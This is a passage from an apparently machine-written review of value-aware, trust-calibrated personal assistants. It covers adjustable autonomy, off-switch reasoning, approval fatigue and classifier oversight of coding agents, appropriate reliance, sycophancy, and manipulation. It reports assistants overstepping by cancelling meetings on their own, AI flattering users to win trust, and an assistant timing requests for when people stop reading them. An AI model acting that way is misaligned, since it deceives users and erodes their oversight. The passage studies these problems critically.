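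The researchers chose the numbers used to convert survey answers into experiences, and every app had exact information about its companions' preferences. The simulation is therefore good evidence that the method works as intended, but much weaker evidence that Frank and Harold would be happy with it.

### Giving a reason without giving everything away

Joan's assistant may have to explain its choices to people who expected something else. In *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience*, Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024) studied agents that choose which reasons to give based on what they and their listeners value. In their example, Bella isn't wearing a mask at the office because the risk of infection is low and masks aggravate her eczema. Her colleague Alice cares about health, so Bella can mention the low risk and leave out her eczema.

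Exanna, an agent built this way, learns rules such as "if there is no risk and I am with a colleague, don't wear a mask". To explain an action, it starts with the rules that led to the action and removes any private details unrelated to either party's values. The listener adds the new information to its own beliefs and accepts the reason if it would then have done the same.

The researchers simulated 200 agents that moved among homes, offices, parties, a park and a hospital during a pandemic. Half valued only health and half valued only freedom. In the first society, agents shared everything they knew. In the second, they shared the full rules behind their actions, and in the third, they used Exanna. Each simulation ran ten times for 30,000 steps.

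| Measure | Share everything | Share full rules | Exanna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons that listeners accepted | 58% | 58% | 60% |
| Social experience, from −3 to 3 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Private information kept back | 0% | about 0% | 25% |
| Departure from own goals, from 0 to 1 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

The gain in accepted reasons is only two percentage points, which the paper calls a large effect because the runs varied little. The paper gives the same two effect sizes for accepted reasons as for social experience, which is probably a copying error. The clearest result is that agents could withhold a quarter of their private information without losing acceptance. Joan's assistant could similarly tell Tom that she has a family commitment on Wednesday without mentioning the clinic.

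The agents could recognise what others valued, which is hard in real life. Exanna also rewards reasons that persuade the listener, whether or not they were the main reasons for the action. If Bella would refuse to wear a mask even when the risk was high, telling Alice that the office is safe would mislead her, even though the statement is true.

No published study seems to have tested Exanna on people. The closest evidence comes from *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, in which Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023) asked people to imagine that a phone assistant had unexpectedly bought them a bus ticket, and to rank five explanations. Including a value, such as the importance of getting home quickly, multiplied the odds that people preferred an explanation by about 11, while including a belief, such as that no bicycle was available, multiplied them by about 2.3. People liked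 the combination of beliefs and values best, even though it wasn't the shortest. The study used one imagined scenario, and people may like an explanation without relying on the agent appropriately.

### Shared values are not permission to act

An agent that gets someone's values right may still not have their permission to act. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) measured the values of 121 people and showed them three AI advisors. For each of eight everyday dilemmas, the first advisor recommended the option the person's values seemed to favour but justified it with the opposing value. The second argued from the person's own value but recommended the opposite option. The third matched the person on both the option and the value.

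When people chose whom to ask for advice, they most often picked the advisor that shared their reasons but reached the opposite decision (40% of choices), possibly because people want advice to show them something new. When they considered using the same advisors for new tasks, their preferences shifted towards the one that shared both their reasons and their decision.

They also refused all three advisors more often when the task was to let one act for them (38% of choices) than when it was to consult one (12%). The tasks were hypothetical, so these figures may not predict what people would do with a real assistant. But many people didn't want any of the advisors to act for them, even though at least one had been built from each person's own values.

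### When to act, ask or wait

Adjustable autonomy is the study of agents that change how much they decide for themselves as the situation changes. Mirsky and colleagues write that an agent may need to choose between acting, asking, waiting, interrupting, refusing and transferring control. The agent also has to consider how long a person will take to answer, and whether an action it has started can still be stopped.

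Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, describe how this went wrong with software assistants that managed meetings for their own research group. An early version learned from examples when to decide for itself. One assistant cancelled a meeting with a director because it had generalised too far from a few cases. In another case, an assistant cancelled the group's weekly meeting when its user didn't answer in time. An assistant also postponed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, without accounting for the nuisance to everyone else.

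The researchers replaced the single decision to act or ask with a sequence of steps, which they call a transfer-of-control strategy. The assistant might ask its user, wait, tell the others that the meeting will start late, ask again, and finally decide itself. Telling the others gives the user more time to answer and keeps colleagues from waiting in the meeting room. The assistant picks the sequence with the highest expected value, taking into account who would decide best, how soon they are likely to answer and how much the delay would disrupt everyone.

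### What a question is worth

"The Off-Switch Game" (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) gives a reason for an agent to let a person stop it. In the game, a robot can act, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait so that a person can switch it off. The robot's goal is to do what the person wants, but it is uncertain what that is. If the person always makes the right choice, the robot never does worse by waiting. It does better whenever it is uncertain whether the plan is good or bad, because the person allows good plans and stops bad ones.

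In the basic game, an agent loses nothing by waiting, but an assistant also has to account for the person's time and mistakes. Suppose Joan's assistant thinks that booking Tuesday at 17:00 has an 80% chance of being right for her, with a value of 1, and a 20% chance of being wrong, with a value of −2. Doing nothing has a value of 0, and asking her a question takes time and attention worth 0.1.

| What the assistant does | Calculation | Expected value |
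|---|---|---|
| Acts without asking | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 | 0.40 |
| Asks someone who is always right | 0.8 × 1 − 0.1 | 0.70 |
| Asks someone careful, who approves 95% of good bookings and stops 70% of bad ones | 0.8 × 0.95 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.30 × 2 − 0.1 | 0.54 |
| Asks someone who approves 95% of everything | 0.8 × 0.95 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.95 × 2 − 0.1 | 0.28 |

The agent does better to ask the careful person than to act without asking, but it does worse if it asks the person who approves nearly everything. That person spends time answering, occasionally rejects a good booking and hardly ever stops a bad one. If people approve 95% of good bookings, asking is worthwhile only when they stop more than 35% of the bad ones.

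The result also depends on how people make mistakes. The noisy-choice formula, with β = 1, predicts that Joan would approve 73% of the good bookings and 12% of the bad ones, which makes asking worth 0.44. But a person who approves out of habit ignores the stakes, so a developer who used the formula would overestimate how much approval protects against bad bookings.

### When the answer comes late

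Joan may not answer before Tom gives the hour to someone else. Suppose she is careful but has only a 70% chance of answering in time. Her decision is worth 0.64 before we subtract 0.1 for asking her, so asking and waiting is worth 0.7 × 0.64 − 0.1 = 0.35, which is less than acting at once. She would need about a 78% chance of answering in time for asking to be worth as much as acting at once.

The assistant could instead ask Joan, wait until the last moment, and book if she hasn't answered. This is worth 0.7 × 0.64 + 0.3 × 0.40 − 0.1 = 0.47, more than either alternative. But the research group lost its weekly meeting this way. An assistant should act without an answer only if it would have been reasonable to act without asking, and Joan should know in advance how the assistant will interpret her silence.

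Sometimes the assistant can make mistakes less harmful instead. If it marks the hour as provisional and Joan can easily cancel, a wrong booking might mean a loss of 0.5 rather than 2. Acting is then worth 0.70 and asking the careful person 0.63, so it makes sense to book the hour and let Joan know. This wouldn't work for telling Tom about the clinic, because the assistant can't take back what it has told him.

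### How often people approve, interrupt and refuse

Evidence from coding agents now suggests that the person who approves 95% of everything is realistic. Anthropic's Claude Code runs commands and changes files, and for a long time it asked for approval of each action by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests stop paying close attention to them. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for most individual and team plans to a setting in which a classifier, a separate program, checks the agent's actions and blocks those that seem dangerous.

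Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users had approved 97% of the requests. Most commands are probably safe, and a careful person would approve those too, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. How people respond to dangerous commands is a better test. Hyrax, a company that wrote about the change, reports that in a test by Anthropic, people stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier stopped 937 (89%). People stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

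A person who stops 5% of bad actions matches the last row of the table. Even the early rate of 17% is only about half the 35% needed to make asking worthwhile in Joan's example, although other costs and probabilities would change that threshold. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since the new setting lets its agent run longer without stopping.

The classifier may recognise a command that would delete someone's files, but it can't determine whether Joan would rather keep an evening free without being given that information. If the classifier blocks an action three times in a row, or 20 times in a session, the agent goes back to asking the person.

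Hyrax reports that users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, which cover more than one step, compared with 3% of individual requests. This suggests that people read plans more carefully, though plans may also contain more to object to. Joan's assistant could show her a draft of the whole week on Monday morning instead of asking about each booking as it arises.

Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is a repost of an Anthropic study that predates the change of default. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of the study, new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while people with at least 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%.

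These two trends are compatible. Experienced users seem to have moved from being in the loop to being on the loop, approving fewer actions in advance and intervening when something looks wrong. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* attributes the change to growing trust, but the figures don't prove it. People who disliked the agent had probably stopped using it long before their 750th session. According to the repost, some users may also have wanted more independence from the start and learned how to change the settings. A 9% interruption rate doesn't measure how many of the agent's mistakes people missed.

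### Agents that ask for help

An agent can ask a person for information as well as approval. Magentic-UI, a research system that Microsoft released in 2025, works on websites and files with a person who can edit its plan, take over the browser or answer its questions. Its developers tested it on GAIA, a set of questions that require several steps of research, and used a language model to simulate the user. Without a user, Magentic-UI completed 30.3% of the tasks. With a simulated user that had extra information about each task, it completed 51.9%. It asked for help in only 10% of tasks, averaging about 1.1 requests in each of those.

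Questions in 10% of the tasks can't explain a gain of more than 20 percentage points, so most of the improvement must have come from the simulated user's other contributions. That user also had useful information, answered immediately and never got tired. The test therefore gives a rough idea of how much the right information can help, but not of how often Joan would have it or how well she would answer after dozens of questions.

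What the assistant asks also matters. Suppose there is a 75% chance that the children will be at their grandparents'. If they are, the booking on Tuesday has a 95% chance of being right. If they are at home, it has only a 35% chance, which makes the overall chance 80%, as in the earlier example. The assistant could ask Joan where the children will be and book only if they are away. That would be worth 0.75 × (0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 2) − 0.1 = 0.54, the same as asking a careful person to approve the booking.

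Joan can answer this question quickly, even when she's tired, because she doesn't have to think through the whole proposal. If the family calendar already shows the visit, the assistant doesn't need to ask. But if the assistant is unsure whether the review matters more than an evening at home, no fact will settle it, and the assistant should ask her directly, at a time when she can think.

### Limits that a calculation cannot lift

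These numbers are not a good reason for an agent to skip approval whenever it expects its user to be careless, because the calculation relies on the agent's own estimates, which could be wrong. For example, the assistant might believe that 80% of its late bookings are right when only 60% are.

| What the assistant does | Value it expects | Actual value |
|---|---|---|
| Acts without asking | 0.40 | −0.20 |
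| Asks the careful person | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Asks the person who approves 95% of everything | 0.28 | −0.29 |

The assistant estimates that a careful person improves the result by 0.14, but the real improvement is 0.43. An overconfident agent therefore undervalues supervision most in the cases where it most needs supervision. It could also underestimate the person. If Joan approves 50 good bookings in a row, she may have stopped reading them, or she may have checked each one and found nothing wrong. Developers can't tell which from the approvals alone, so they would have to test her with known mistakes.

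Habitual approval isn't useful even when the agent is overconfident. In the last row, asking is still worse than acting, and doing nothing would be better than both. A developer who finds that users approve everything should first try asking fewer and clearer questions, and let the agent do less on its own until that works.

The calculation also includes only the effects on Joan, so it leaves out Tom and her partner unless someone adds them. Joan may also have reasons for a limit other than catching mistakes. She might want to approve every message to her manager because she will have to answer for it, or because she thinks a person should write to another person. Mirsky and colleagues argue that an agent should respect the limits a user has chosen, even as it gains more autonomy.

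Fixed limits can also become outdated. A rule that made sense in the first week may waste Joan's time a year later, and she may never get round to changing it. The assistant could suggest a change and show her evidence, such as the fact that she altered none of the last 60 routine bookings, as long as she makes the decision. She might then let it move internal meetings at its discretion between 9:00 and 16:30, require it to ask about anything later, and forbid it to mention her partner's appointments to anyone. The assistant would calculate whether a question was worth asking when it moved internal meetings within those hours, but would follow her fixed rules in the other two cases.

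## Trust, trustworthiness and appropriate reliance

Joan now lets her assistant move internal meetings without asking her. Whether that is wise depends on how well the assistant does the job, not on how she feels about it. Trust is a person's attitude towards a system. Reliance is an act, such as following the assistant's advice or letting it book a room. Trustworthiness consists of the qualities of a system that make it right to rely on it for a given task.

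Definitions of trust vary, but *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust* (Tielman, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) finds some common ground. Someone who trusts another party could be harmed by what that party does, and doesn't know for certain what it will do. If Joan could foresee every booking, she would not need to trust the assistant. Distrust is the belief that the other party may act against one's interests, so a new user with no opinion yet neither trusts nor distrusts the assistant.

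People sometimes rely on software they distrust, for instance because their employer offers nothing else. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated trust in an AI and willingness to rely on it correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations, so it accounted for only about 18% of the variation in reliance. People who used the underlying evidence more also tended to report less trust, so a developer who aims for high trust scores could end up favouring software whose users check less.

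### When trust and trustworthiness come apart

| | Trustworthy for the task | Not trustworthy for the task |
|---|---|---|
| **Trusted** | Joan lets the assistant move internal meetings, and it moves them correctly | Joan lets it explain why she is busy, and it tells Tom about the clinic |
| **Not trusted** | Joan recalculates every time difference, although the assistant always gets them right | Joan won't let it choose between the review and the children, and it has no good basis for choosing |

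The same assistant can be trustworthy in one case and not in another, because trustworthiness depends on the task and on who is relying on the system. Tom's assistant, for example, may serve Tom faithfully but overstate to Joan how full his week is.

*Trust should correspond to Trustworthiness* (Centeio Jorge, Mehrotra et al., 2021) defines one party's trust in another as a belief about how trustworthy the other is towards them. Trust is appropriate when that belief is accurate. Someone who trusts an incompetent driver may end up in a crash. Distrusting a competent driver may mean having to walk, which is usually a smaller loss, but unwarranted distrust can also do harm. Joan's needless checking of time differences, for example, takes attention away from the messages she ought to read.

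### Ability, benevolence and integrity

The best-known account of trustworthiness comes from organisational research. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), whose definitions Centeio Jorge and colleagues quote, describe trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. People base this willingness on the other party's ability (having the skills for the task), benevolence (wanting to do good to the person who trusts them, apart from any profit) and integrity (keeping to principles that this person finds acceptable).

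Castelfranchi and Falcone's account of trust, which comes from research on agents, centres on beliefs about competence and willingness. The distinction matters when something goes wrong. If Tom's assistant never offers Wednesday because it can't read his calendar, better access will solve the problem, but it won't help if the assistant is saving Wednesday for a more important client. Huang and Kwiatkowska's *Reasoning About Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* represents the two beliefs separately in a formal logic, so that an agent can assign one probability to another's capability and a different one to its willingness.

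Ability and integrity are fairly easy to apply to software, since a tester can observe whether an assistant completes its tasks and follows its rules. Benevolence is harder to apply because it concerns what the trusted party wants. One could attribute benevolence only to the software's makers and principals. Tielman and colleagues lean towards this view when they describe trust as a belief that the other party will keep to a contract, and place the obligation for an AI system on its developer. This has the advantage of identifying someone who can answer for a failure.

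But the makers' motives don't settle how the software behaves. A well-meaning developer might give an assistant a badly chosen objective, and a company that cares only about profit may still sell one that serves its users well. It seems better to reserve "benevolence" for people and to ask whose interests the software favours when interests conflict. A tester could offer Joan's assistant two times that suit her equally, one of which her employer prefers, and then make the employer's choice gradually worse for Joan. How much worse it gets before the assistant stops recommending it measures how strongly the assistant favours the employer over her. The test doesn't depend on whether software can want things.

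### Can the agent deliver today?

People often judge trustworthiness by past performance. Akintunde, Yazdanpanah and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Specification of Actual Trust in Multiagent Systems*, give the example of a delivery vehicle with a good record but a nearly empty battery, which makes its record a poor guide to whether it will complete the next delivery. They propose a notion of actual trust, which depends on what an agent can do in the present situation.

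Under one definition, an agent trusts a group to achieve a result when two conditions hold. First, in every situation the agent can't tell apart from the real one, the group must have an action available that produces the result, whatever everyone outside the group does. Second, the result must be consistent with the intentions of every member of the group.

Suppose the vehicle has completed all of its last 200 deliveries, intends to make the next one, and needs a 30% charge to do so. The dispatcher has actual trust in the vehicle if the screen shows a 40% charge, but not if it shows 20%, despite the perfect record. Suppose instead that the screen shows only whether the battery is above or below half. At 40% the vehicle could make the delivery, but the dispatcher can't rule out a charge of 20%, so there is no actual trust. Showing the exact charge would create it without any change to the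 vehicle.

Adding members to a group can also destroy trust. Joan might trust Tom and his assistant to arrange an hour with her, but not if the group also includes a manager who intends to keep Tom's week clear. This result is sensible, and a definition based on ability alone could miss it.

The definition assumes that everyone declares their intentions publicly and never changes them, and Akintunde and colleagues don't model beliefs. Joan, however, has intentions she hasn't told anyone about, and some of them conflict. The definition requires a guaranteed result, which few people could offer. Joan can't guarantee that she will answer a question by noon, because a child might fall ill, so under this definition her assistant could never trust her to answer. The group also needs only to have a suitable action available, and might not know which one it is.

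So far the only worked example is a sender and a receiver exchanging a single bit of information. *Trust Modelling and Verification Using Event-B* (Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah, 2023) proposes a formal method that would let developers add further aspects of trust one at a time. Even so, this notion of trust seems best suited to the software and equipment in a system. For people, past performance is often the best evidence available. Akintunde and colleagues partly accept this when they suggest using it to narrow down the candidates. The assistant could check that Joan is at work today and then use her past reply times to estimate when she will answer.

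### Measuring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Researchers can measure it in an experiment if they know which advice is right. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge whether the prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Each person saw 16 cars. Some saw only the AI's overall verdict. Others also saw its separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications, a written explanation, or both. The table compares the decisions of the group that saw the least with those of the group that saw the most, as percentages of all decisions in each group.

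| What happened | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 50.8% | 58.0% |
| Right advice rejected (under-reliance) | 24.2% | 17.0% |
| Wrong advice accepted (over-reliance) | 14.1% | 16.1% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 10.9% | 8.9% |
| Correct decisions in total | 61.8% | 66.9% |

People made more correct decisions with the fuller display, but they didn't get much better at telling right advice from wrong. With the overall verdict alone, they accepted 68% of the right advice and 56% of the wrong advice. With the fuller display, they accepted 77% and 65%. They had become more willing to accept advice, which helps when the AI is usually right. At these acceptance rates, the fuller display would have lowered their accuracy if the AI had been right less than about 47% of the time.

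A person who accepted everything would have scored 75%, more than any group in the experiment, so accuracy alone can't show whether people rely on an AI appropriately.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found no agreement on a measure. About half used over-reliance and under-reliance, as in the table. This has a weakness, because someone who accepts right advice may already have reached the same answer alone. Ten studies instead recorded what people decided before they saw the advice, and looked at the cases where the advice differed:

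- **Relative AI reliance** is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and it was right.
- **Relative self-reliance** is how often they keep their own answer when they were right and it was wrong.

Suppose Joan picks a time for each of 100 meetings before seeing the assistant's choice. In 20 cases she is wrong and the assistant is right, and she switches in 15, so her relative AI reliance is 0.75. In 10 cases she is right and the assistant is wrong, and she keeps her answer in four, so her relative self-reliance is 0.4. She usually accepts the assistant's corrections, but she too often abandons her own correct answers.

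Getting this extra detail requires people to decide twice. Joan uses an assistant to avoid picking a time for every meeting, so she may behave differently in such a test than in an ordinary week. Also, 20 of the 22 studies tested novices, who may know less about the task than Joan knows about her own calendar.

These measures also assess reliance by its outcomes. Someone who accepts advice from a source that is right 99 times in 100 has acted reasonably even when the advice turns out to be wrong, so reliance should be assessed over many decisions. When the choice is between the review and the children, there is no correct answer to score it against. A developer could ask Joan a week later whether she still endorses the choice, but that measures something closer to regret.

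### Explanations and confident wording

Developers often add explanations to help people notice bad reasoning. In the car experiment, explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, while rejection of wrong advice went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Showing the separate verdicts also raised acceptance, but only when the two verdicts agreed. People treated agreement as evidence that the AI was right, although Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that it was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. Agreement probably is useful evidence in ordinary life, so relying on it was reasonable, but here it made people more likely to accept the AI's advice without helping them spot errors.

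Earlier results were similar. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reports that explanations had rarely produced appropriate reliance and had sometimes harmed it. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with those that only pointed to features of the case, but lowered relative self-reliance by between 1% and 25% compared with no explanation. Raees and Papangelis found better results for second opinions and for designs that make people think before they can accept the advice. Joan might tolerate such a design for a message to her manager, but not for every room booking.

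Confident wording also affects reliance. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) describes a test in which bilingual participants, 45 for each language, saw an AI's answers to trivia questions. They relied on strongly worded answers between 55% and 79% of the time, depending on the language. The researchers estimated the risk of misplaced reliance by multiplying these rates by how often a model was overconfident. For GPT-4o, an older model, the estimated risk ranged from about 7% to 12%. A developer who checked the assistant's tone only in English could therefore misjudge the risk for Tom's colleagues abroad. The questions were deliberately hard, so participants had little knowledge of their own to use. Joan knows her own week, so she would probably be less easily swayed about it.

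### Flattery

A sycophantic AI tells people what they want to hear. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two studies in which interacting with such a model increased people's trust in both its capability and its morals. Their stated likelihood of using it again for similar questions was also 13% higher. The flattery made people trust the model's integrity more, although agreeing with everyone is not evidence of integrity.

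*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people. When they could choose between AI styles, most people preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because of the quality of its advice. By the end of a three-week study, people who used the sycophantic AI were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real social interactions.

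The effect may be weaker in everyday tasks. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary AI with two sycophantic versions and a deliberately objective one. Trust in the ordinary AI did not differ significantly from trust in the sycophantic versions. Participants trusted the objective version less, rating it 3.73 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.26 for the ordinary AI. The ordinary AI may already have flattered people enough, or the objective one may simply have been curt. Either way, a company that trained its assistant to maximise user ratings would have a reason to make it less objective.

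### Do shared values create trust?

Past performance does not help an agent judge whether to trust another in a new situation. In *A Value-based Trust Assessment Model for Multi-agent Systems*, Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues (2019) suggest using shared values instead. In their model, an agent's trust in another is the number of values they share minus the number of its own values that conflict with the other's.

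Suppose Joan values discretion, punctuality, family time and thrift, while a scheduling agent promotes discretion, punctuality, long hours, constant availability and novelty. They share two values, and one of Joan's, family time, conflicts with the agent's, so her trust in the agent is 2 − 1 = 1. Two of the agent's values, long hours and constant availability, conflict with family time, so its trust in her is 2 − 2 = 0.

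When agents delegate, the score also depends on whose values are counted. In one example, a carpenter building a chair for a client has to choose a painter. The same painter scores −1 if the carpenter cautiously counts only values that all three share, 0 if the carpenter also counts values that the painter shares with only the carpenter or only the client, and 1 if the carpenter ignores the client's values. A chain of agents could therefore drift away from what the client cares about even though each agent looks trustworthy to the one before it. Joan's assistant should take her values into account when it hands work to another agent.

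This model assumes that developers have explicitly programmed every agent's values, and it gives every value the same weight. Shared values also don't guarantee competence, since a painter who shares all of a person's values may still be unable to paint. Chhogyal and colleagues intend the model to be combined with any available evidence of reliability.

Evidence from people is less clear. Park and colleagues built their advisors from each person's own values, yet the people with the strongest preference for one value over another were the most likely to turn down advice or a draft, possibly because people who care deeply about something want to do it themselves. When the task was to draft a message, 41% of the third with the strongest preferences chose no advisor, compared with 16% of the third with the weakest. This finding was exploratory, but it is the opposite of what one would expect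 if shared values were enough for trust.

### The same model can watch or steer

A model that helps an agent serve a person can also help someone control that person. Suppose Joan's assistant has learned that she stops reading requests after about fifty. The assistant could use this to ask her fewer questions, but her employer could use it to mark her down as careless. A company that wanted her to accept an inconvenient meeting could send the request after the first fifty, when she is no longer reading them. Mirsky and colleagues make the general point that theory of mind supports deception as well as cooperation.

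Helping users can be hard to distinguish from steering them, even in well-intentioned research. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes an assistant that offers supporting explanations when a user's trust is low, so that the user doesn't reject good advice. The same method would work just as well to stop users from rejecting bad advice.

Software that monitors factory workers for their safety can also be used to judge their performance. *Towards a Value-Complemented Framework for Enabling Human Monitoring in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pfister, Vierhauser and colleagues, 2025) considers software that tracks workers and warns anyone who walks into an area where robots operate. If the worker doesn't leave, it alerts emergency staff. In the paper's example, workers want to be able to withdraw their consent to tracking, and managers want to hold people accountable for accidents. Safety takes priority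 in this example, so workers can't opt out, but there is still the question of how often the system should record their position. The same records would show who takes long breaks. The paper mentions reports that Amazon monitored warehouse workers to assess their performance.

Strong evidence now shows that AI can influence people's opinions and behaviour. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. On a 100-point scale of agreement with a political position, AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to AI raised donations by 21 pence and talking to a canvasser raised them by 7 pence.

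The AI's advantage came largely from the amount of information it supplied. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 and only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People's sense that their partner had made things up barely correlated with how much was false (0.05).

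AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. But these effects came from single conversations between strangers, while Joan talks to her assistant every day. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the real consequences may depend on how often people talk to AI.

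These results complicate the objection to modelling people. The AI persuaded strangers by supplying information, so leaving out the human model would not make an assistant harmless. A model would add knowledge of when Joan is tired and which arguments she finds hard to resist. Refusing to write a model down does not prevent misuse either, since a company can exploit a record of clicks instead. Still, an accurate model is more useful to a manipulator than a crude one, and the person it describes bears the harm. The objection seems decisive against a detailed model held by someone whose interests conflict with that person's, but it is much weaker against a narrow model that the person controls.

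### How much would safeguards help?

Limiting what the system collects is the most dependable protection, because nobody can misuse data that doesn't exist. The factory system needs to detect that someone is in the danger area, but perhaps not identify them, and there is no safety reason to keep the record for a year once that person has left unharmed. Joan's assistant could store the rule "ask at most five questions a day" and delete the reply times it was based on. Keeping less data reduces accuracy somewhat, and the developer loses evidence that might have explained a later failure. Limits on collection also do little to prevent inference, since even a single weekly appointment can reveal an illness.

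Limits on how data may be used are weaker, because they restrict people who already have the data. A promise to use location records only for safety means little if the managers who assess performance can open them. It means more if those managers have no access and someone independent of them can see who has it. Accident investigations are a hard case, because they serve safety and also assign blame. Workers and managers would need to agree on how the records may be used in investigations before the first accident.

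Limits on use are the most direct answer to steering, and the hardest to define. If the assistant waits until Joan has finished a call before reminding her about the family calendar, it is using a model of her attention to influence her, and she would probably be grateful. A reasonable test is whether she would still accept the influence if she knew how the assistant had chosen the message and its timing, and the fifty-first request fails it. Limits on the length and speed of messages are easier to enforce because they don't depend on intentions. The persuasion experiments suggest that such limits remove much of AI's advantage, though the limited AI was still as persuasive as a trained debater. Slower messages would also make the assistant less useful for simple questions, since users won't want to wait a minute and a half to hear which room is free.

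Letting people see and correct the model mainly helps by exposing mistakes. Joan can delete "likes evening meetings" if the assistant inferred it from a deadline. But few people will read the record regularly, and an entry doesn't show everything the software does with it. Correction can also conflict with accountability, since a worker could erase the record of entering a dangerous area. Keeping the original entry beside the correction would prevent that loss. Joan's partner, who has never opened the app, also needs access, at least to the entries about the partner.

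None of these safeguards works well alone, and Pfister and colleagues' framework has not yet had a full workplace trial. Developers could answer most of the objection by collecting less data, keeping the model from anyone with a competing interest, and showing it to the people it describes. If they can't do all three, a less helpful assistant is the better choice.

### Conditions for a trustworthy system

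A system that includes people needs more than good software to be trustworthy. To be trustworthy for a given task, it has to meet all the conditions below. For example, an assistant that always books the right room is still unfit to write to Tom if it would mention the clinic in the message.

| Condition | A result that would show failure |
|---|---|
| The agent can do the task now, with its present access and information | It accepts a booking for a calendar it can't open |
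| The people and the software together get the required results, given the attention people really pay | Too many wrong bookings get past Joan at the end of a busy morning |
| When interests conflict, the agent favours the people it is supposed to serve | It recommends a time that is worse for Joan because her employer prefers it |
| It keeps to fixed limits even when breaking one would bring a better result | It reveals a private appointment to secure a meeting |
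| People accept its wrong advice much less often than its right advice | A new explanation raises both rates equally |
| Its stated confidence matches its accuracy, and its advice doesn't change to please the user | It is wrong in a third of the cases where it reports 90% confidence |
| Each item it stores about a person serves a stated task, and nobody can use it for another | Joan's manager can look up her reply times |
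| It influences people only in ways they would accept if they knew how it worked | It saves unwelcome requests for when Joan is tired |
| Everyone it describes can see and correct what it holds about them | Joan's partner has no way to remove a false entry |

Several of these conditions can be checked only against a threshold, such as a maximum number of wrong bookings per thousand. The people whom mistakes would harm should have a say in setting these thresholds, including those who never use the system.

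## Requirements, verification and responsibility

Suppose Joan and her partner agree that the assistant may reveal one of the partner's appointments in at most two of every thousand messages. The threshold has no effect until developers turn it into a requirement, check that the design can meet it, and monitor whether the running assistant meets it. Someone also has to be responsible for the messages that go wrong. Software engineers have long done this for security, but they have much less practice with most other values.

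### How much attention values get

Perera, Mougouei and colleagues (2019), in *A Study on the Prevalence of Human Values in Software Engineering Publications*, classified 1,350 papers from four leading conferences and journals between 2015 and 2018. They counted a paper only if its main contribution was to define, refine, measure, deliver or validate a value in software, and 216 papers (16%) qualified. Schwartz's ten values divide into 58 narrower ones, and no qualifying paper was classified under 35 of these. The raters agreed on a general category for 195 papers, of which 80 concerned security and none concerned tradition, stimulation or hedonism.

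The count of 35 probably overstates the problem. The list includes "mature love", which few programs need to support, and the raters saw only titles, abstracts and keywords. Research papers also don't show what engineers do at work.

Complaints from users are closer to practice. Obie, Hussain and colleagues (2020), in *A First Look at Human Values-Violation in App Reviews*, analysed 22,119 reviews of 12 apps. Their software flagged 26.5% of the reviews as describing a violation because they were negative and contained words related to values. One disabled user, for example, complained that a parking app found no space near a hospital. On test data, 69% of the flagged reviews described real violations, and the software found 83% of all violations. If those rates held for the whole collection, the true share would be about 22% (0.265 × 0.69 / 0.83). Reviews come only from people who use an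 app and bother to write, so Joan's partner would not appear in such a study.

Developers now also write instructions for AI agents, which researchers can examine for ethical principles. *Ethics by Configuration* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) examined 40,079 instruction files for coding agents in 8,893 public software projects. Of these files, 39.4% contained at least one statement that matched a principle of AI ethics. Accountability appeared in 20.6% of files, the ability to contest a decision in only 1.2%, and human, social and environmental wellbeing in 0.6%. A closer reading of 93 files about fairness found no mention of discrimination. They were about matters such as translation and access for people with disabilities.

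Gao and colleagues acknowledge that many of these instructions may simply be good engineering practice. Nobody has tested whether the agents follow them. The instructions mostly concern developers and maintainers, and seldom users. An earlier survey that the paper cites found fewer methods for building and testing values than for stating them as requirements.

### Rules with exceptions

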